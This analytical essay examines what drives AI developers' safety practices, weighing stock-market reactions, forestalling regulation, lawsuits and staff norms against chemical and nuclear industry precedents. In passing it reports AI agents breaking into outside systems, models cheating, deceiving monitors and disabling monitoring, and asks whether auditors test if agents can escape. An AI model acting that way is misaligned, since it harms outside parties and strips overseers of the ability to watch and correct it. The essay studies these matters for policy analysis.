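Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. The mistake harmed no one. Investors probably feared that Google's search engine would lose users to Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. The fall suggests that investors punish signs of a weak product, but it provides very little evidence of how they would react to harm to strangers.

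The reaction to Anthropic's delay on November 30 at first looks like strong evidence that investors reward caution. The shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9% from the previous trading day, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's market value. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports a view in the market that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

To estimate the effect of the announcement, we first subtract the market's return. The Nasdaq index rose by 1.45% that day, which leaves an abnormal return of about 14.4 percentage points. But AI shares rose much more than the index. Alphabet rose by 7.4%, and if we use it as the comparison, the abnormal return falls to 8.5 points.

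Several other things happened on the same day.

- The shares joined a group of global MSCI indices at the close of trading, which forced funds that track those indices to buy them.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
- Traders speculated that November's revenue had beaten expectations.
- The price had dropped below the $83 issue price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters.

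Another German analysis, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), concludes that outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most. An event study normally uses months of earlier prices to estimate how a share moves, but Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks. Minute-by-minute prices would help. The shares opened at $96.71, so about a third of the day's gain came before trading began. If Amodei published his essay after the opening, it can't have caused that third.

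The size of the rise is also a reason for doubt. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns a little under $8 billion of revenue in six weeks. A six-week delay to a training run seems unlikely to make the company worth $190 billion more, unless investors took the delay as a sign of something larger, such as years of better relations with regulators.

The rise can explain the delay only if managers expected it, but a chief executive who has seen the rise has less reason to fear the market when she considers another delay. Shareholders can do little beyond buying and selling, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26.

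### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The prospectus is useful because Anthropic wrote it for people hoping to profit from its shares. Amodei tells the public in his essays that safety has cost the company revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors in a September draft of the prospectus that it believed in building safe systems and that "the market will reward it". Both statements can be true if safety costs money now and earns it back later. But each audience heard the version it was likely to prefer, so neither statement is good evidence of why the company acts as it does.

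Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. In it, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive", admitted the returns were unclear, and said it had to divide its limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. Anthropic has said elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and the company chose what to count as safety work.

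The draft gave investors little reason to expect delays. It said that new models drive usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. The version filed in October warned that the company might have to withdraw or retrain a released model at significant expense. thezvi reads that version as playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety and ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

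Five weeks later, the company delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else. Its managers may have thought six weeks was too short to count as slowing down, or they may have changed their minds. They may also have been more willing to delay than they wanted investors to know. Knowing when they made the decision would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. If managers had already decided on the delay by then and thought investors would care, the final prospectus should have mentioned it.

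Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if the registration statement misstates an important fact or misleads by omitting one. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors can also sue over a misleading blog post, but they generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic for years had little to lose by warning of existential risk, and that the warnings helped distinguish it from its rivals. It adds that the same warnings carry legal liability when they appear in a prospectus.

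I think this is right about statements of fact but only partly right about warnings. A company runs little legal risk by warning of too many dangers, but it may be sued if it leaves one out and that danger materialises, so lawyers add warnings freely. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's 93 pages are still unusual, since SpaceX's section took up 38. They show that the company and its lawyers thought these dangers were worth mentioning, but they are much weaker evidence of how far the dangers influence its decisions.

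Statements are more persuasive when they make the shares less attractive and lawyers did not need them for protection, but the prospectus contains few of these. A stated belief that the market will reward safety is also hard to prove false in court, so the law gives readers little extra reason to trust it. The regulator's staff routinely review such filings and send comments before a sale, but every American prospectus, including this one, must carry a notice on its cover that the regulator has not judged its accuracy.

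Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is mostly because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, so it covers harm to the public when that harm might lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales for the company. An investigator can use the filing to see which harms the company expects to pay for.

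### Comparing seen and unseen practices

If developers took equal care with practices that outsiders can see and those they can't, that would count strongly against reputation as the explanation. Developers have low published scores for how well they secure their model weights, a practice customers rarely see, but these scores can't settle the question because they reflect only what companies disclose.

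A fairer test compares two practices that are similarly dangerous and expensive, only one of which is visible. For example, an investigator could compare a model's safeguards when customers use it with its safeguards when the developer's own staff and agents use it. The public version has far more users, so some difference would be reasonable, and the company's own risk assessments can show how much. If its experts rated the internal use as equally risky and managers still monitored it much less, reputation becomes a more likely explanation, although competition could also explain the gap, because strict monitoring slows research.

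The evaluators who began working inside OpenAI after the November agreements provide another test, since they raise the chance that outsiders will learn about practices that used to be hidden. In the example at the start of this section, raising that chance from 20% to 50% is enough to make a developer keep its safeguards. If reputation is what restrains OpenAI, it should become more careful in the areas that the evaluators can examine and write about, and its care should stay the same elsewhere.

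A sincere company might show some of the same pattern, because it would fix the flaws that evaluators pointed out. The improvements to look for are therefore those OpenAI made after it signed the agreements and before the evaluators had reported anything. A company that was already doing its best would have had no reason to make improvements at that moment, and only in the areas the evaluators were going to examine.

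## Testing the threat of regulation and lawsuits

Customers seldom punish a company for harming strangers, so strangers depend mostly on the law for protection. A law can influence a company before it is passed. A developer that expects a strict statute may adopt safeguards milder than the statute would require, hoping that legislators will lose interest. It may also hope to shape the statute through its safeguards, since legislators often copy what leading companies already do. Or it may be preparing for court, where a record of precautions helps show that it was not negligent. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of future government regulation the most obvious pressure on industries to regulate themselves.

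These purposes lead to somewhat different conduct. A company that wants to prevent a new law needs restraint that legislators and voters will notice. One preparing for court needs good records, which nobody else may look at until something goes wrong.

### The forestalling model

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when forestalling succeeds. Their model has three steps.

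1. Companies choose how much voluntary restraint to adopt.
2. The public sees the result and decides whether to campaign for a law. Organising a campaign is expensive.
3. If the public does campaign, it and the companies lobby against each other, and the outcome determines how strict the law is.

When developers restrain themselves voluntarily, the public has less left to gain from a law. Nobody campaigns for a law once that gain is smaller than the cost of the campaign.

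Suppose, using invented numbers, that each safeguard is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $5 million. A campaign has an even chance of producing a law that requires eight safeguards, and the industry would spend $6 million fighting it. An industry that does nothing and faces a campaign expects to lose $26 million, which is the $6 million plus half the $40 million cost of eight safeguards. The table shows how the industry's best choice changes as campaigns become cheaper.

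| Cost of a campaign to the public | Safeguards needed to prevent it | Cost of those safeguards | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0 | $0 | Nothing, because nobody would campaign |
| $30 million | 2 | $10 million | Adopts two safeguards |
| $20 million | 4 | $20 million | Adopts four safeguards |
| $10 million | 6 | $30 million | Adopts none and fights the campaign |

Restraint rises with the threat, but in the last row the threat is so strong that companies would lose more by restraining themselves enough to avert it than by fighting it. Officials who want voluntary restraint therefore need a threat that companies believe in but think they can still avert.

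Both sides can gain when the industry forestalls a law. When a campaign costs the public $20 million, the industry saves $6 million by adopting four safeguards. The public gets safeguards worth $40 million without campaigning, compared with an expected $20 million from a campaign after its cost. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which both sides gain in their model, but the result depends on the public being able to see what companies do. If companies can fake the four safeguards, they avoid the law and the public gets nothing.

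Maxwell and colleagues tested the model by using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat, since people who are already organised can campaign more easily. Companies reduced their toxic releases more where membership grew. This supports the model, but people who join conservation groups are also customers, neighbours and employees, so the result does not clearly separate fear of law from other pressures on a company.

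### What the chemical industry did

The American chemical industry had a strong reason to forestall regulation after 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part.

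The programme included more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

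King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers to begin with. In the simpler analysis, they also improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that joining did not help.

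But the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Comparing members with non-members can show whether the programme worked, but it cannot measure the effect of the threat of law, because both groups faced it. Companies outside the programme may have cut their emissions because they feared action by Congress, or because the public could now look up what each plant released.

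Companies choose whether to join, which makes the comparison difficult. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this problem for 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution, so the plant's later emissions are better evidence of the effect of membership.

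With this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7% to 9% in some calculations and no clear effect in others.

The result for accidents was much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method puts the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate is the same. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents. The contrast with pollution may be partly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly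 harm strangers and attract little attention. The industry's fear of new laws had also come from an accident rather than from routine emissions.

### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required outside certification for a programme that nobody had checked, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change, and neither found a statistically significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

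The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a draft of the emissions study that certification required companies to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not to meet a particular level of emissions. A heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was in order.

The draft also shows that Responsible Care did not prevent regulation. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in the original programme in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so some of what members had promised voluntarily became a legal duty. The programme may still have delayed these laws or made them milder.

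### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with a large improvement in safety. Its teams inspected and graded plants, and chief executives heard how their plants compared with everyone else's. A poor grade embarrassed them in front of peers whose own companies were at risk, because another serious accident at one company might have closed the whole industry.

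The institute also had the backing of a regulator. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessment of a company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peer pressure and government power worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the institute then pressed the owner's board about management failures. The company's top executives soon left.

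| | Responsible Care before certification | Responsible Care after certification | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The company itself | Outside auditors | Inspectors from the institute |
| What they checked | Progress in adopting management practices | Whether a management system existed | How well the plant was run |
| Who could punish | The association, which expelled nobody | The association | The institute through peers, and the regulator by closing a plant |
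| Result | Fewer accidents, no reduction in pollution | No measurable further effect | Large safety gains, according to Rees |

The nuclear evidence looks stronger than it is when set beside the chemical studies. Every American operator joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its own rules after the accident. Finally, nuclear companies faced little competition. A local monopoly that could pass its costs to customers did not lose business when it closed a reactor for repairs, but an AI developer may lose business if it stops to fix a model.

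The successful programmes seem to have checked actual performance and had somebody able and willing to punish failure. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* adds that the threat can come from campaign groups as well as governments, and that effective programmes give members a forum for changing the rules.

Stronger threats may not always help. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

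This fits the forestalling model better than it first appears to. A company can make a promise in response to a threat, but if it promised only to make the threat go away, it has little reason to keep the promise afterwards. Regular inspection gives it a reason, because officials will notice if it doesn't follow through.

### American AI policy from 2023 to 2025

Regulation seemed fairly likely in July 2023, when AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Congress was holding hearings on AI, and that October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

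President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. In its AI plan, published that July, his administration promised to use the government's tools to keep the government from slowing innovation. But Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that those tools may not free developers from state law or foreign regulation. January 2025 is therefore a useful but imperfect test, because the federal threat fell sharply while state and foreign threats remained.

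Some conduct did weaken in the following months. Anthropic removed a list of the Biden-era commitments from its website, but when critics noticed, it said it still stood by them. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and took about three weeks to publish a first, short safety report. But OpenAI had taken nearly three months to publish its full safety report on GPT-4o in 2024, under Biden, so the change of president is a poor explanation for late reports.

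In another case, a developer strengthened its safeguards when the threat of American regulation seemed to be weakening. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. On the day the House voted, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft and against helping people make weapons than any of its earlier models had. The company had first promised such safeguards in 2023, and European duties were about to begin, so fear of law may have played some part. But fear of American law can hardly explain why the company kept its promise at that time.

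The most direct test would be to count again how many of their promises to the White House the companies kept. The scores described earlier stop three weeks before Trump took office. Scores for 2025 and 2026 would show whether the companies did less once the administration that had asked for the promises was gone.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

The threat then came from the states. Most leading developers already published safety frameworks when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so they found the new requirement to publish and follow one fairly easy to meet.

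But a law that enforces written promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. This could explain why Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. If critics are right that Anthropic put its duties under SB 53 in a separate, weaker document, though, the law posed little threat to the main policy. OpenAI's timing also counts against this explanation, because it added its clause on careless rivals in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the bill. Lawyers' comments on drafts of either policy would be much better evidence than the dates.

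### The White House accord

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
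- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The accord has no legal force, although it mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

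The accord may not have been a response to a threat from the government that sponsored it. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as a move in the other direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing". Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may choose such agreements in environmental policy as weak substitutes when political opposition makes stronger measures impossible. A public agreement can therefore be a sign that companies face little threat of stronger measures.

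But the companies had other governments to worry about. California was investigating OpenAI, and Congress looked like it might change hands. Signing a mild federal agreement is a sensible way to argue that states and a new Congress needn't act. If that was the purpose, the signatories will more readily take steps that outsiders can see, such as naming an auditor, than steps that outsiders can't see, such as letting the auditor examine a model that only staff use.

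In early December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to announce a process for internal controls by December 31, which was already their deadline for hiring an auditor, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make failure easier to notice, but no official can fine a company for missing one.

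The chemical industry's experience suggests looking closely at what the auditors check. Under the accord, they assess whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". If a company intends its controls to do very little, a favourable finding is weak evidence of safety. The auditor would have to test whether agents can still escape, as well as whether the company has a procedure to prevent it. Microsoft is a possible comparison because it did not sign. If it hires a similar auditor on a similar schedule, the accord itself probably made little difference.

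### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest example of an AI developer changing its conduct after legal pressure is xAI, whose chatbot Grok operates on the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs, and it often posted the results publicly. India's government demanded changes on January 2, 2026. On January 8 the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. The next day X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, so it was now charging for the feature that had caused the scandal.

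Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on January 12 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. On January 14 California's attorney general announced another. The same day, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

X also announced that it would block the creation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. This is almost exactly what we would expect if X were responding to the threat of law. A company acting from conviction would have had no reason to limit the block to those places, because a woman in a country without such a law suffers the same harm. The block is best recorded as compliance, since the law already required it. The limits on editing went further, because X applied them everywhere.

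Public anger was growing at the same time, so reputation may explain part of the retreat. But X kept the feature running through more than a week of bad publicity and made its first change a day after the Commission's order. The two pressures also overlap, because regulators act sooner when the public is angry.

When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new limits, its public posts had improved, but it still produced sexualised images in response to most of their private requests. Short and Toffel's results lead us to expect something like this from a company that changes course under threat when regulators cannot easily watch it.

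### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes two main claims. He says OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. He also says its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on either claim yet.

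The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, would owe $200,000 each. If it counted one violation for every Californian OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, they would owe $2.5 billion each.

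Such cases can also take many years. Santa Clara County in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000, won on a public nuisance theory, and reached a final settlement of $305 million only in 2019. A developer that discounts the future at 25% a year would treat a $1 billion penalty due in ten years as a cost of about $107 million today. An early court order to stop certain tests would be a much greater threat to a company in a close race.

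California also has a financial reason to be gentle with the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A threat to drive either company away would therefore be hard to believe, but a demand for better safeguards is more credible because the state can get them without losing the companies.

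OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued. The lawsuit cannot have caused them, because METR had proposed an assessment in October. The state's investigation might have caused them, since OpenAI knew about it by then, but Altman's September pledge of access or the White House accord might have too. To separate these causes, a researcher would need the dates of OpenAI's drafts and any advice from its lawyers. If OpenAI widened the assessors' access soon after receiving the state's subpoena, the legal threat would become a better explanation.

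The sequence of events is clearer for lawsuits over harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT, which it released before the end of September. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that in September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could review OpenAI's plan to restructure, also urged it to "amplify safety". The timing of the controls fits legal pressure, though the company may have been working on them already. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

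### How a promise becomes a deception case

American law generally does not require companies to promise that their products are safe, but officials can treat a promise as deception if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking promises about users' privacy that it had made in its own privacy policy, and the company accepted a binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, one of the largest penalties in the commission's history.

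Bonta's case rests on a similar idea. According to the Associated Press, he contrasts OpenAI's promises about safety with models that cheated, deceived their monitors and attacked outside systems. OpenAI replies that it has worked openly to understand and correct its models' misbehaviour. The dispute may therefore depend on what OpenAI promised, since it is harder to disprove that the company "takes safety seriously" than that it monitors every agent.

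This kind of liability can make a developer keep its promises, but it can also lead the developer to promise or disclose less. OpenAI supplied much of the evidence against itself. It told the state about the loss-of-control incidents, and Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safest not to look for such problems, or not to write them down.

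An investigator should therefore record conduct and disclosure separately after November 2026. If other developers tighten their tests and keep publishing the results, the lawsuit probably improved safety. If their reports become shorter and vaguer while incidents continue, it mainly led them to disclose less. Laws that require incident reports reduce this problem, because developers can then be penalized for staying silent too.

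The lawsuit's effect also depends on whether courts distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together, demanding that they suspend further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). If courts treated all four alike regardless of their precautions, extra precautions would not legally protect any of them.

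### Whether developers could pay

Victims of an accident usually have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. They don't have to show that it broke a promise, as they would in a deception case. Causation may be hard to prove if a criminal used the model. If victims of a $10 billion attack could prove their case only one time in five, the developer's expected bill would be $2 billion, and it would have reason to take only the precautions that a $2 billion attack would justify.

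Following common practice helps a company defend itself in court, which is one reason to join a voluntary programme. King and Lenox describe membership in Responsible Care as a form of insurance, because a company could tell a court that it had done what others did. But a court can rule that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a precaution, as an American appeals court did in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. It held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have brought warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A developer might therefore lose in court for omitting a safeguard that only one rival used.

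The largest developers can pay for ordinary harm. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied without permission. But developers could not pay for a catastrophe that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. As with reputation, losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt a company give it no further reason to be careful.

Insurance can make money available to victims, and an insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to improve before anything happens. But insurers have little past data for pricing AI catastrophes, and a flaw in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

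Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that policy covers, all operators contribute to a shared fund. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion in coverage. Because every operator pays for a serious accident at any plant, each has a financial reason to want the others inspected. The act also caps the industry's liability, so operators still don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

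A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to check each other. If five companies had to share equally the cost of any accident above $1 billion, a $10 billion accident at one of them would cost each of the others $1.8 billion. Each company would therefore want to know whether the others' agents could escape, and would have good reason to demand inspections before paying into the fund. But the company that caused the accident would pay $2.8 billion instead of the full $10 billion, so the fund could make developers less careful if the inspections were weak.

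## Testing professional norms and the power of staff

A developer's staff already see most of what an outside inspector would look for. They can influence the company through professional norms, which are standards of conduct that members of an occupation enforce on themselves and each other, or through bargaining power. The two are easy to confuse. An engineer following a professional norm may refuse to skip a safety test because people in her occupation don't skip them. If she has bargaining power, her managers may keep the test because she would be hard to replace if she left.

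When jobs are scarce, employees should lose bargaining power but keep their professional norms. Norms explain what employees do and bargaining power explains what managers concede, so it helps to watch both groups. If engineers keep objecting during a slump but managers stop giving in, the norm has survived and the earlier concessions probably came from bargaining power. If the objections also stop, either the norm was weak or the engineers still hold it but are afraid to speak.

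Staff can lose bargaining power quickly when a boom ends, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 researchers threaten to leave over a contract. In a boom, each has a 25% chance of leaving and would cost $5 million to replace, so managers expect to lose $50 million. They would give up a contract worth $15 million, but not one worth $250 million. In a slump, each has a 5% chance of leaving and would cost $2 million to replace. The expected loss falls to $4 million, so managers would keep even the $15 million contract.

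### Why people do their jobs

People learn professional norms partly through training, before they have an employer to please. Colleagues then judge each other by those norms, and may not want to work with a researcher who hides a bad result. Jobs add their own expectations, such as that the head of safety testing will object when tests are missing, even if she would rather not. If the model later does harm, people will ask who approved the release.

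A more cynical theory predicts some of the same behaviour. Suppose nobody at Larkfield, the invented developer, cares about safety, not even its head of safety testing. She would still run tests, because an accident would give her rivals an excuse to remove her and make her hard for allies to defend. Faking the results would be even riskier than skipping the tests, since any subordinate who found out could use it against her. She would do her job to a middling standard and cheat a little where nobody was likely to notice.

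If the cynical theory is right, staff will work carefully where people can tell whose fault a failure was, and carelessly elsewhere. They also won't raise problems that nobody would have blamed them for missing.

Two older studies of ethics staff at technology companies offer a partial test. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley whose job was to make their companies more ethical. These staff worked within three industry assumptions: that clever engineers can solve ethical problems themselves, that technology can fix most problems, and that ethics has to be compatible with profit. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed employees responsible for bringing ethics into AI products. These employees struggled to get attention when product launches came first, their work was hard to measure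 in companies that rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on.

Most of this fits the cynical theory, because a manager who neglects something nobody measures is hard to blame. But Ali and colleagues also found that employees who raised ethical problems took considerable personal risks. Someone who only wanted to protect her position would have kept quiet. This is evidence that a norm or personal conviction affected what they did, though companies may have picked unusually principled people for these jobs. Both studies also predate frontier developers' current safety teams, whose work on testing models is easier to measure.

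### Occupations that can expel their members

In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the engineers responsible. Because a structural engineer can lose her licence and her employer cannot restore it, she can tell a manager who wants a quick signature that signing could end her career.

Licensing an occupation can also make its members' refusals harder to get around. In February 2006 two anaesthetists withdrew from an execution in California hours before it was due, citing medical ethics, and the state called it off. The state could not easily replace them because other anaesthetists were bound by the same professional rules.

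AI researchers don't need a licence to work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but people can train models without being members. If one researcher refuses a task, her manager can give it to someone else, who breaks no rule by accepting it.

AI research also lacks an agreed rule about when to refuse. Engineers have much clearer instructions about what to do when they think a bridge will probably fall. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said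 Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company. The two men largely agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about what a responsible researcher should do.

### Asilomar

The standard example of scientists restraining themselves comes from genetics. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

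About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with laboratory precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous kinds. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines for the research it funded.

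The scientists had other reasons for restraint. Lawyers at the conference warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many participants feared that politicians would write stricter rules if scientists did not write their own. But Berg and his colleagues made their request before any government had threatened to act, which is some evidence that a professional norm motivated them.

Commercial rivals differ from the biologists of 1974, most of whom worked at universities, shared a few sources of funding and published their methods. Colleagues would probably have noticed any biologist who ignored the request. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists could speak freely then, whereas many now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

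In 1977 a University of California team broke the norm while competing with a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin. The team used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified version. The norm, by then backed by a funder, was strong enough to make the team start again but had not prevented the breach.

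AI researchers met at the same place in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Unlike the biologists, they did not name any experiments that they would not do, which made the principles easier to sign and much harder to break.

### What AI researchers want

Surveys suggest that many researchers want more caution, but they do not show a settled norm. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. About two thirds wanted safety research prioritized more, and a majority thought institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. About 70% wanted safety research prioritized more, but respondents were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for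 humanity.

These surveys covered published researchers, many of them at universities, who may not be representative of the staff of frontier developers. They also measured opinions, and it is easier to state an opinion than to resign over it. A more useful survey would ask employees what they would do if their company broke a particular promise, and repeat the question after a round of layoffs.

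Petitions can mislead in the other direction, because people who are content with a policy rarely organise. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2020 that most of the American AI professionals they surveyed felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Someone who had followed only the 2018 protests at Google might have expected most of them to object.

### Google's military contracts in 2018 and 2026

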